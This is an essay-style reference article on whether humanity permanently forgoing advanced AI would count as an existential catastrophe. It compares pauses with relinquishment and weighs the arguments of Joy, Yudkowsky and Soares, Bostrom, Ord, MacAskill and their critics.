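# Permanent Relinquishment of Advanced AI as a Failure by the Standard of Human Flourishing

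## What a pause, an indefinite pause and permanent relinquishment are

Permanent relinquishment of advanced AI is the outcome in which humanity never builds artificial intelligence able to do nearly all human intellectual work. Advanced AI here means AI at that level or above, up to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A treaty could bring about permanent relinquishment. It could also happen without anyone choosing it, if one government after another declined to lift a temporary halt.

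The topic grew out of the debate over AI risk. Many researchers and campaigners want developers to slow or stop work on the most capable systems, because nobody yet knows how to make much stronger ones safe. Many of the same people hope humanity will eventually build advanced AI, once it knows how to do so safely. If the halt never ended, humanity might avoid extinction but still miss most of what it could have become. Some philosophers count that loss, like extinction, as an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Others think a safe and decent world without advanced AI would not be a catastrophe.

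### Three outcomes that begin alike

A pause is a halt to frontier AI development (work on the largest and most capable systems of the day) that those who impose it intend to end. An indefinite pause is a halt with no fixed end date, which may last forever. Permanent relinquishment means that advanced AI is never developed, whether or not anyone intended that outcome.

Suppose the world's governments shut down a group of data centres. If they agree to a six-month closure and the data centres then reopen, that is a pause. If they agree to keep them shut until scientists can show that the work is safe, with no end date, that is an indefinite pause. If scientists never manage to show this, or no government dares to trust their conclusion, and the data centres stay shut for as long as there are people, the same agreement results in permanent relinquishment. An observer on the first day could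 not tell which of the three had begun. Even a century later, an observer could not tell an indefinite pause that will last forever from one that will end the next year.

People who argue about pausing AI often mean different things by "pause". *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a 2023 debate among forecasters and AI-risk activists, reports that the participants could not agree on what the word meant. One of them, David Manheim, was most surprised by how misleading the terms were. The post sorts the proposals into a simple pause of about six months, a "surgical" pause just before AI becomes dangerous, a regulatory pause that lasts until an agency is ready, a total stop, and no pause. These labels mostly describe how much stops and when, rather than for how long. The post suggests that a total stop might buy only a few decades, because training methods and hardware keep improving.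 It considers heavy regulation potentially more stable, since many industries stay heavily regulated forever without much complaint. A milder measure could therefore outlast a total stop, and even become permanent.

### Survival and flourishing

Whether permanent relinquishment counts as a failure depends on whether we use the survival standard, which measures whether humanity survives, or the flourishing standard, which measures how much of the best achievable future comes about. Survival also matters under the flourishing standard, because humanity can achieve nothing more once it is extinct.

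If people lived in peace and reasonable health for as long as the Earth could support them, with roughly the science they have now, the survival standard would count this as a complete success, but it might be close to a complete failure by the flourishing standard, depending on how much better things could have been.

An example with invented numbers shows how the survival and flourishing standards disagree. Extinction has a value of 0, the best achievable future has a value of 1, and the halted world, which is certain to survive, has a value of *h* = 0.01. Building advanced AI now has a chance *x* = 0.2 of causing extinction and otherwise leads to a future with a value of *v* = 0.5. The halted world is better by the survival standard, because its chance of survival is 100% rather than 80%. But building has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, compared with 0.01 for the halted world, so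 it is better by the flourishing standard. The same is true whenever (1 − *x*) × *v* is greater than *h*, which here means any extinction risk below 98%.

The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on *h*. Someone who thinks a peaceful human world already holds most of what is worth having might set it at 0.45, and then the halted world scores higher on both standards. The calculation also leaves out the option that most supporters of a pause want, which is to build later. If ten or thirty years of work cut the extinction risk to 5%, building later would be worth 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, more than building at once and far more than stopping for ever at *h* = 0.01. The flourishing standard can therefore favour a very long pause over building at once, provided that the pause ends.

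It is generous to assume that a world that halted AI development would be safe. *Pause For Thought* puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but the chance that a world without AI ends in death or steep decline within a hundred years at more than 50%, with engineered pathogens as the most likely cause. These are one blogger's guesses, but if they are roughly right, a permanent halt could also fail the survival standard.

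Another objection to a permanent halt considers only people now alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) starts by comparing two choices, launching superintelligence immediately or never launching it. He assumes that the average living person has 40 more years without it. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, which means when *x* is below about 97%. The threshold is this high largely because the only alternative is never launching. Bostrom goes on to consider when to launch, and in many of those cases some delay is better than launching immediately. He also sets future generations aside in this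 paper, so the 97% figure does not measure whether the species survives or how much of its potential it realises.

### From Joy's essay to a worldwide moratorium

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known early case for relinquishment in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for Wired (2000). He was concerned not only with AI but with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics more broadly. He feared that their products might copy themselves, and that knowledge alone, without rare materials or large factories, might be enough for mass destruction. He considered spreading into space and building defensive shields, but rejected both because he thought escape would leave most people behind and the shields would be at least as dangerous as the threats they guarded against. That left relinquishment, which meant limiting development of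 the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy took biological weapons as his model. The United States gave them up unilaterally after realising that they were hard to invent but easy to copy, and the conventions of 1972 and 1993 later made the renunciation of biological and chemical weapons part of international law. Joy named no date or condition for resuming the work, and wrote that some knowledge is "best forgone". He meant relinquishment as a policy people choose, whereas permanent relinquishment is an outcome that could come about without any decision.

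Joy himself acknowledged that verification would be harder for the new technologies because they had obvious commercial uses. The comparison has another weakness by the standard of human flourishing. Hardly anyone believes that humanity's best future requires biological weapons, so a permanent ban on them gives up almost nothing. Advanced AI might cure diseases and do science, so giving it up permanently could mean losing enormous benefits. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered Joy on different grounds in *Promise and Peril*. He held that the developments were inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

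In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter that eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves. Nine days later, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. The letter, which ends with the hope of a long "AI summer" and a flourishing future with AI, is a clear example of a pause, at least in intention.

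The laboratories did not stop. When the six months ended, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of a draft international agreement estimates that by 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations. GPT-4 was the first model to pass that scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares now directs it.

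Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), published in *TIME* within days of the letter, he called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Part of his reasoning was that AI had taken more than sixty years to get from the first idea to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman intelligence safe could reasonably take at least half as long. On that estimate, the moratorium could sensibly end after about thirty years at the earliest, so even this drastic proposal allowed for an eventual end.

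### What Yudkowsky and Soares want

Yudkowsky and Soares set out their position at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Bostrom remarks in a footnote that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after some presumably very long delay. Their own texts support both points, although the book's title and the draft treaty on its website could be read as a case for never building it.

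The treaty's *Article XV* provides that the treaty "shall be of unlimited duration" and sets no condition under which it would end. A state may withdraw on twelve months' notice, but inspectors must remove or disable its large chip clusters during that period, and the remaining parties may still act against it if they find credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. The commentary beside the article notes that treaties of unlimited duration do end. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade gave way to a successor in 1994, and the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, 32 years after signing it.

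In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes for himself and Soares that they would "consider it a great tragedy" if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. He sees the choice as one between rushing ahead, which kills everyone and so yields no benefits, and taking the time to do the job properly. He therefore calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. On this evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares hold the flourishing standard, and they disagree about the odds with people who want to move faster.

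Bostrom's footnote is a little too narrow about how they expect to get there. He mentions a crack team of genetically engineered supergeniuses. *Why would making humans smarter help?* does call enhancing human intelligence the most promising course after a shutdown, on the grounds that somewhat smarter people would keep much the same brains and emotions as everyone else. But it presents enhancement as one example among many, and urges humanity to look into several paths that do not rely on AI.

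Their draft treaty does not fully match what they hope for. The preamble to *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", which implies that conditions may change. Article I, which creates the duty, forbids developing superintelligence by any means and has no such qualification. A government that inherited this treaty in 2080 would find a prohibition that looks permanent, with only that phrase in the preamble to suggest it was meant to be temporary. The newer agreement from MIRI's governance team is closer to a pause. Its title refers to the "premature" creation of superintelligence, the parties would hold a review conference every three years, and MIRI describes its purpose as breathing room for, among other things, research into how to design superhuman minds safely.

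Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses the book of hiding all this. It argues that readers who learn humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence would naturally conclude that it never should, while a 2024 MIRI report states that failing to build such systems someday "would be tragic". The complaint has some force, because the book argues against building superintelligence and readers can easily miss that it means "not yet". But the complaint also goes too far. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, a hostile review from the opposite side, quotes a footnote in the book that describes life from Earth, superhuman minds included, eventually filling the stars. The Truthdig article also claims that the book's authors want superintelligence as soon as possible, which is hard to reconcile with their wanting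 a worldwide shutdown first and expecting safety to take decades.

### Never, or not yet

Fewer people seem to argue outright for "never" than for "not yet". Joy is the clearest example discussed here, and he did not think he was settling for less. He doubted that economic growth had brought unalloyed happiness, did not think near-immortality through robotics was the only possible utopia or the most desirable one, and wanted people to find other outlets for their creative powers. Someone who agrees with him can accept the flourishing standard but deny that the best achievable future contains superintelligent machines. They might add that humans can keep growing wiser and more capable by their own efforts, so giving up advanced AI would still leave other ways to flourish.

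Larger coalitions have stopped short of that. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence of September 2025, which has some 134,000 signatures by the institute's count, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. This is an indefinite pause with an exit condition, a stated test that ends the pause once it is met. People who want superintelligence soon after the safety problem is solved can sign the statement, and so can people who privately expect the problem never to be solved.

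A single company could also halt its own work without waiting for a treaty. Astral Codex Ten reports that OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind promised to spend their lead over competitors on safety when the time was right, but describes some of these promises as easier to believe than others. If such a company stopped training its strongest models until it trusted its safeguards, and set no end date, that would be an indefinite pause by the definitions above. It would be a mild one, because the company itself would decide when the condition was met and would have strong commercial reasons to decide soon.

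## Why losing humanity's potential counts as an existential catastrophe

Permanent relinquishment need not kill anyone. Philosophers who nevertheless class it with extinction are thinking about what it would prevent.

Most arguments for this view start from the definition in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which counts a risk as existential if it could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or could cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of what that life might desirably become. Bostrom uses "humanity" for any intelligent life that began on Earth, so our descendants could change a great deal without this being an existential catastrophe. He suggests that permanently ruling out such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe.

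He then sorts the catastrophes by whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, his term for productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In a flawed realization, it reaches maturity but in a way that wastes most of the value, and no one can correct this. For instance, machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving a rich civilisation with no one to enjoy the wealth. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

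Stagnation comes in three forms. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, collapse and recover repeatedly, or plateau, which means that progress levels off somewhere above today's level but far below maturity. Bostrom's example of a plateau is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. He adds in a note that universal surveillance, along with drugs or other treatments that act on the brain, might make such a regime impossible to overthrow.

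Permanent relinquishment fits this category better than any other in the scheme, although a ban on advanced AI would be much narrower than a ban on technological change. Medicine, energy and spaceflight could keep improving, so whether the result is a true plateau depends on how far these fields could get without AI.

Bostrom argues that the longer the period, the more likely a civilisation is to leave its plateau, either by reaching maturity or by collapsing. He compares humanity to a rocket in midair. A rocket can stand on the launch pad or drift in space for a long time, but if it hovers to save fuel, it will crash when the fuel runs out. This is a warning against halting halfway, though he also allows that the shortest path to maturity may not be the best one, and that some technologies might doom any civilisation that acquires them before it has enough insight and coordination.

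Calling an outcome permanent stagnation does not show that it is bad. Bostrom defines extinction and stagnation in purely descriptive terms, and he says outright that an existential catastrophe can be beneficial if it prevents a worse one. If advanced AI were certain to kill everyone whenever it was built, a permanent ban would be the best choice available, even though it would still be stagnation. His rule of thumb, "maxipok", does not account for this. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Taken literally, it gives no reason to prefer a peaceful world that never builds AI to an empty planet, because both count as existential catastrophes.

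### Potential destroyed and potential unused

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He includes extinction, an unrecoverable worldwide collapse of civilisation, and a failed world with no way back. In each case, he explains later in the book, humanity gets "locked into a bad set of futures". *Beyond Existential Risk*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, also stresses that such a catastrophe does not require extinction, and gives the example of a global totalitarian regime that the world never escapes.

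If every generation for the next million years debated advanced AI honestly, voted freely, and decided against it, humanity would never reach maturity (assuming for the moment that maturity requires AI). This would be permanent stagnation, but it would be hard to say when anyone destroyed humanity's potential, since each generation could have chosen differently. If the first generation had instead built an enforcement system that nobody could ever dismantle, the loss would date from the system's creation. Bostrom writes in one place of the destruction of humanity's potential and in another of humanity's failure to realise it, without remarking on the difference.

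Ord's third category, unrecoverable dystopia, also fits a pleasant world poorly. He describes it as civilisation in "a terrible form, with little or no value", and a healthy, peaceful society without advanced AI does not sound terrible. Such a society belongs in his scheme only if a set of futures can be bad because of how much better the alternatives were. Anyone who calls permanent relinquishment a catastrophe therefore has to say how much better the alternatives were.

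### Three estimates of what humanity could lose

Bostrom gives three estimates of humanity's potential, and they differ enormously.

The smallest estimate assumes that everyone stays on Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, humanity could live a total of 10^18 person-years, or 10^16 lives of a hundred years each.

The second estimate is for biological humans who settle other planets. It assumes that they can reach everything within about 15 billion light years, that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live, and that each such planet remains habitable for a billion years. This gives at least 10^34 years of life. Bostrom concedes that several of the inputs are debatable, but changing them by a factor of a thousand would still leave an astronomical number.

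Bostrom's third estimate counts minds that run on computers instead of in biological bodies. He assumes that a whole-brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces the workings of a human brain, would have experiences as we do. He also assumes that a star could power 10^42 operations a second on computers built with advanced nanotechnology, and that a human brain performs about 10^17. One star could then run 10^25 minds at once. Over five billion years, all the stars within reach could support at least 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length.

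Bostrom aims to show how much it matters to prevent existential catastrophes. Even with the Earth-only figure, reducing the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred million lives in expectation. This argument works well for extinction, which loses everything in all three estimates, but less well for permanent relinquishment. A world without advanced AI could still have all 10^16 lives on Earth if it lasted long enough, so under the smallest estimate, the only loss would be in how good those lives are.

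If doing without advanced AI meant staying on Earth, humanity would get 10^18 years of life out of a possible 10^34, or one part in ten thousand trillion. Compared with the emulation estimate, the share is one part in 10^36. Both fractions are so close to zero that someone who values the future by adding up worthwhile years of life would see little difference between permanent relinquishment and extinction.

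Bostrom also quotes a comparison by the philosopher Derek Parfit that counts against calling relinquishment an existential catastrophe. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would end a human history that might run for another billion years. That history would continue in a world that gave up AI, so in Parfit's comparison permanent relinquishment looks like a kind of peace.

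### Why "later" costs so little and "never" so much

Ten years before that paper, Bostrom (2003) estimated in *Astronomical Waste* how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes ours, and assumed it contains about 10^13 stars. On the same assumptions about computers and brains, each century of delay in settling it loses about 10^38 possible lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. With only ten billion biological humans around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

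Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers might seem like a reason to progress as fast as possible. He writes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

He leaves out the arithmetic, which is roughly as follows. Suppose that a future among the stars would last a billion years and be about equally good throughout. Starting ten million years late would forfeit 1% of its value. Raising the chance of that future by one percentage point would add 1% of its value in expectation, so the two balance. Galaxies last for billions of years, which makes the acceptable delay even longer. On the original billion-year assumption, a thirty-year pause would lose only three parts in a hundred million of the value, while never starting would lose all of it.

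This is how someone can use one theory to approve of an extremely long pause and still condemn a permanent one. The distinction is easy to miss, partly because people use the name of Bostrom's paper in two ways. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers often use the phrase for the cost of humanity failing to expand into space, whereas the paper was about the cost of expanding late. Someone who quotes the loss per second as an objection to a pause is using Bostrom's point about the cost of delay against his conclusion that reducing existential risk matters more than speed.

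The region we could settle is also shrinking, because the accelerating expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. According to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), light sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, which are less than 5% of the galaxies we can observe. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* puts the yearly loss at about 160 billion stars, enough for one large galaxy.

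That loss is small compared with what remains, so it is a weaker reason to hurry than it sounds. A signal sent a year later falls about one light year short, so the sphere loses around one part in 5.5 billion of its volume each year. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of it, and waiting ten million about 0.2%. In a comment on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord similarly gives millions of years as an upper bound on how long humanity has before it starts to lose appreciable fractions of its future. These estimates rely on the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that the limits might be quite different if the expansion turned out not to be accelerating.

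Delay might even do no harm in the long run. In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) argues that the long-run value of faster progress depends on whether it also brings forward the end of humanity. If humanity will end at a fixed date, set by physics for example, then a late start means a shorter future. But if the end comes a certain time after we develop some technology, a delay postpones our future without shortening it. Never developing the technology, however, removes the part of our future that depended on it.

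In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) objects that Bostrom's argument for patience needs four assumptions. The first is that value rises in proportion to resources, so that two galaxies are worth twice as much as one. The second is that replacing everyone now alive with equally happy strangers involves no moral loss. The third is that a delay doesn't change how good the eventual civilisation is. The fourth is that a good thing counts as much in the far future as it does today.

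Barnett singles out the third assumption as empirically weak, and he has a point. If human values are so fragile that we fear building the wrong ones into AI, we could also lose them over a million years of cultural change. That change could also improve them, as many supporters of a long delay hope. The fourth assumption matters more than it seems to. If we discount the future by just a hundredth of a percent a year, a civilisation that begins in ten million years is worth practically nothing today, so a very long pause is as bad as a permanent one. The two differ sharply only for people who care about the distant future nearly as much as the present.

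### Survival multiplied by flourishing

Bostrom's scheme mostly classifies outcomes by whether a catastrophe has happened, while the philosopher William MacAskill's model allows for degrees. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of the future as the chance that we survive this century multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. He measures the second factor, flourishing, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best feasible future, the kind we would get if things went exceptionally well.

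He illustrates it with an 80% chance of survival and a flourishing score of 10%, which are close to his own views. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing every threat to survival would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the futures in which we survive as good as possible would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Improving flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival. By the same arithmetic, a permanent ban that made survival certain but reduced flourishing from 10% to 8% would leave the expected value at 0.08.

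Permanent relinquishment can count as a failure of survival in this model, rather than of flourishing, even if people remain alive. In the formal version, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a world fails to survive if something happens by 2100 that all but guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. A halted world worth 0.01, the figure in the earlier invented example, has therefore survived and is flourishing at 1%, but one worth 0.0005 has not survived, even if billions of contented people live in it. If value is proportional to the number of years lived, a humanity that stays on Earth for a billion years is worth something like 10^-16, far below the threshold.

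The date in the definition also matters. A ban that people could still realistically lift in 2101 would reduce the expected quality of the future, but it would not count as a failure to survive.

MacAskill gives a reason to think that even a very good world without advanced AI might score low. He says people tend to imagine utopia as a society like ours without its worst faults and with plenty of the things we already want. He suggests, without claiming to have shown it, that the step from today's world to this "common-sense utopia" could be very small compared with the step from there to the best futures we could achieve. A world that gave up advanced AI and did well in every other respect would probably look a lot like a common-sense utopia. The whole disagreement over relinquishment could therefore be restated as a disagreement about the size of that second step.

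MacAskill's estimates also give some support to the view that permanent relinquishment would not be an existential catastrophe. He expects the average future in which we survive to be worth less than a tenth of the best one, and he is not referring to AI bans. If he is right, humanity will probably miss most of its potential even if it builds advanced AI. We should then compare a world that halts AI with an expected value of 0.1, or perhaps 0.01, rather than with the best future's value of 1. Relinquishment still looks terrible if it is worth 10^-16, but if it is worth 0.05, it is a serious disappointment hardly comparable to extinction.

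### Whether humanity's potential depends on advanced AI

The argument so far assumes that a humanity without advanced AI would remain far from technological maturity. At first sight, this is true by definition. Bostrom's list of things a mature civilisation could presumably do includes settling space with self-replicating probes, enhancing human biology, building extremely powerful computers and using them to create superintelligent minds. A humanity that could not build superintelligence would lack one of these abilities.

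But he adds in a note that a mature civilisation need not use all of these technologies, as long as it could develop and deploy them easily and quickly if it decided to. A civilisation that knew exactly how to build superintelligence safely, but chose never to do so, would therefore be technologically mature. This would be permanent relinquishment without permanent stagnation, and whether it was a flawed realization would depend on what the civilisation did with everything else it had.

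It is harder to see how they would get the plans. The treaties that Yudkowsky, Soares and MIRI propose would restrict large training runs and the chips needed for them, and Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. A civilisation that had obeyed such rules for a thousand years might be unable to build superintelligence quickly. It would then have to achieve everything else on Bostrom's list, and gain the understanding behind it, in some other way.

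Ordinary science is the plainest alternative to advanced AI, and the argument about delay strongly supports it. Suppose that research is a thousand times slower without advanced AI. What AI could discover in a century would then take 100,000 years, half as long as our species has existed by Ord's dating. The part of the universe within our reach would shrink by about 0.002% in that time. People alive today would lose a great deal by waiting, but anyone who accepts Bostrom's case for tolerating a delay of ten million years cannot object that ordinary science is too slow.

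One objection to permanent relinquishment is that progress without advanced AI might stop. Some problems may be beyond any human mind, however long it works on them, just as no number of generations of chimpanzees would arrive at calculus. The natural reply is human enhancement, which Yudkowsky and Soares favour as a way to prepare for superintelligence. People much cleverer than any now living might be able to enhance their own successors further. Nobody knows how far that could go. Brains, unlike computers, have to fit inside bodies and run on food, but it is also unknown whether maturity requires minds beyond what biology allows.

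Narrow tools are another way to extend human ability. In his comment on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord writes that humanity does not have to take the risk of reaching superintelligence, and that a well-managed world would develop many narrower and safer tools instead. His examples are Wikipedia, Mathematica (a program for doing mathematics) and theorem provers, which construct or check mathematical proofs. People still direct the research when they use such tools for parts of the work.

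Space settlement might be beyond what humanity could achieve without advanced AI. A probe a thousand light years away would have to wait two thousand years for a reply from Earth, so it would need to mine, build, repair itself and deal with surprises without help. That may take something close to advanced AI. But bacteria copy themselves in many conditions without any intelligence, and human crews could provide the intelligence on their own ships. We therefore can't be confident either way about whether biological humans could settle other stars without advanced AI.

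Emulated minds are a clearer case. A program that thinks like a person can do a person's intellectual work, so it is either advanced AI or so close to it that any serious ban would cover it. The hardware alone would violate such a ban. At Bostrom's figure of 10^17 operations per second for each brain, a million emulated people would perform 10^25 operations every hundred seconds, about as many as it took to train GPT-4.

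A civilisation that tries to reach maturity without advanced AI faces a further difficulty. The more it learns about computing and the brain, the easier advanced AI becomes to build, until any laboratory could make it. Relinquishment would then last only as long as people kept choosing it.

How much humanity would lose by never building advanced AI therefore depends on which of Bostrom's futures we have in mind. It need not lose any of the 10^16 lives on Earth, and with enough time it might not lose much of the 10^34 years of biological life in space. It would lose almost all of the 10^54 years of emulated life. If we value a future by adding up the years of life in it, a civilisation of happy biological humans spread across billions of galaxies would count as an existential catastrophe, because it would have realised only one part in 10^20 of its potential. Some people will accept that,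 but others will see it as a good reason to doubt that we should value futures this way.

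## Moral views on which permanent relinquishment is no catastrophe

People who call permanent relinquishment a catastrophe usually assume that value keeps growing with resources, that it matters whether merely possible people come to exist, that a bigger future is better, and that technology is the right measure of humanity's potential. Philosophers have rejected each of these assumptions. Giving one up weakens the case for calling relinquishment a catastrophe, though usually less than critics of the assumption hope.

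### How much a small, good world is worth

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes the common-sense utopia that a halted world might at best resemble. In this utopia, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all very happy, at peace, and free to live more or less as they like. Nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer.

On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, Moorhouse and MacAskill give that utopia an illustrative value of 0.0001 on a view where value has no upper limit, and 0.8 on a view where it does. Someone who values the utopia at 0.8 would give it up for a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction only if the chance of the best feasible future were above 80%. For that person, a permanent ban that secured the utopia would be better than building advanced AI whenever building carried an extinction risk above 20%,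 even if survival guaranteed the best feasible future. At 0.0001, with the same guarantee, the ban is better only if the risk exceeds 99.99%.

The case for an upper limit on value is that having no limit leads to choices that look mad. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value rises in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible, and a utopia around one star would achieve far less. We would then have to prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guarantee of the one-star utopia.

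Defenders of the expansive view reply that the limit's effect depends on what it applies to. If it applies to the whole universe, total value rises along a curve that gradually flattens. But the universe is probably enormous and may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, so anything humanity adds is a tiny step along that curve. Over so small a step the curve is almost straight, so twice as much of a good thing is about twice as good, and the limit makes no practical difference.

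Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, reach a similar result for views that do not simply add up the value of each life. The simplest example is average utilitarianism, which judges a world by the average welfare of everyone in it. Suppose *N* beings live elsewhere with average welfare *A*, and humanity adds a much smaller number *n* of lives with welfare *w*. The average changes by roughly *n*(*w* − *A*)/*N*. Since *N* is the same whatever we do, only *n*(*w* − *A*) matters, and adding twice as many lives at the same above-average welfare does twice as much good. This is a critical-level view, which counts how far each life's welfare is above or below a set level, in this case *A*. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the actual population elsewhere may be large enough for such results to apply.

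The limit could instead apply to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. A halted world gets its high score from this version, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find implausible. One problem is how to combine good and bad. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, a future with a million galaxies of good lives and a million galaxies of equally bad ones is worth nothing, but adding a single common-sense utopia around one star makes it mostly great. If we limit the good and the bad separately, a civilisation spread across every reachable star falls short of half its possible value if it contains even one star system's worth of bad things.

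That sensitivity gives a small civilisation an advantage, because it has less room for atrocities. A peaceful Earth could score higher than a civilisation of a billion galaxies with one hellish solar system, but it would have to be almost free of atrocities itself. Tens of billions of farmed animals now live in misery each year, and a world that gave up advanced AI but continued this for a billion years would do badly even on the view used to defend it. Bounded value is hard to state without odd results, but so is unbounded value, whose defenders still have to accept the 0.001% gamble.

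### People who may never exist

Nearly all of the lives in Bostrom's estimates belong to people who do not exist yet. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having been born. The philosopher Teruji Thomas examines a closely related idea, the Asymmetry, according to which we ought to avoid creating bad lives but have no duty to create good ones. If that is right, it is no loss if galaxies stay empty. People alive today could still lose a great deal, including centuries of extra life each on the assumptions of Bostrom's 2026 paper, so someone with a person-affecting view may well regret relinquishment for their sake. Bostrom also argued in 2013 that the size of the future matters even on a person-affecting view, because mature technology could let existing people live for as long as they had the physical resources.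 This argument works only if people now alive would survive until that technology arrived. If advanced AI were 300 years away in any case, they would lose almost nothing from a ban, and the only people with a complaint would be those whose existence may depend on what we decide.

### When a bigger future is worse

Some philosophers do not think a longer future is better. Bostrom cites James Lenman, who argued that it matters little when humanity dies out, provided it is not too soon. People with suffering-focused views go further, because they care much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness. In one of the views that Moorhouse and MacAskill compare, the best feasible future is worth 1 and the worst is worth −10,000. On that view, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of the worst future is enough to cancel out a near-certainty of the best.

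Someone who weighs things this way might welcome a ban on advanced AI. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that digital beings, if there are many of them, will dramatically outnumber biological ones, and they consider a future in which humans own digital beings and treat them however they wish. A lasting ban would prevent that population from existing. It might also prevent humanity from settling other stars, and on some suffering-focused views such settlement is itself a moral catastrophe. The best outcome might be to leave most of the reachable universe as a nature preserve.

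In Bostrom's scheme, an existential catastrophe need not be bad all things considered, so someone can agree that a permanent ban on advanced AI is an existential catastrophe and still welcome it. He also grants that some theories of value make certain forms of human extinction relatively benign. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, an online essay, treats the three kinds of catastrophe as distinct but partly overlapping, so an existential catastrophe could prevent a catastrophe of suffering.

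But a halted world would still contain suffering, since wild animals would go on starving and being eaten. Bostrom suggests in a note that, if helping them is an important value, a technologically mature civilisation that failed to do so might count as a flawed realization. A civilisation that never acquired the means to help could hardly do better. The argument for halting may also extend to human extinction, because an empty Earth has less chance of a dreadful future than a halted world does. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people who think there is a limit to how good the future can be, but not to how bad, may end up favouring extinction, which most supporters of a pause want to prevent.

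### Whether technology is the right yardstick

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to how existential risk researchers measure potential. They argue that the field has been dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs: that there is value in moving beyond the present human form (transhumanism), that the sum of everyone's wellbeing should be as large as possible (total utilitarianism), and that we may have to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future, even at the expense of people today (strong longtermism).

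Cremer and Kemp's strongest example is very close to permanent relinquishment. Under Bostrom's original definition, extinction in a nuclear war is an existential catastrophe, and so is a billion years of sustainable, equitable life without major technological progress. They suspect that many people would refuse to treat the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom calls the other kinds of existential catastrophe "of comparable seriousness" to extinction, which doesn't quite equate them but is close enough for the criticism to apply.

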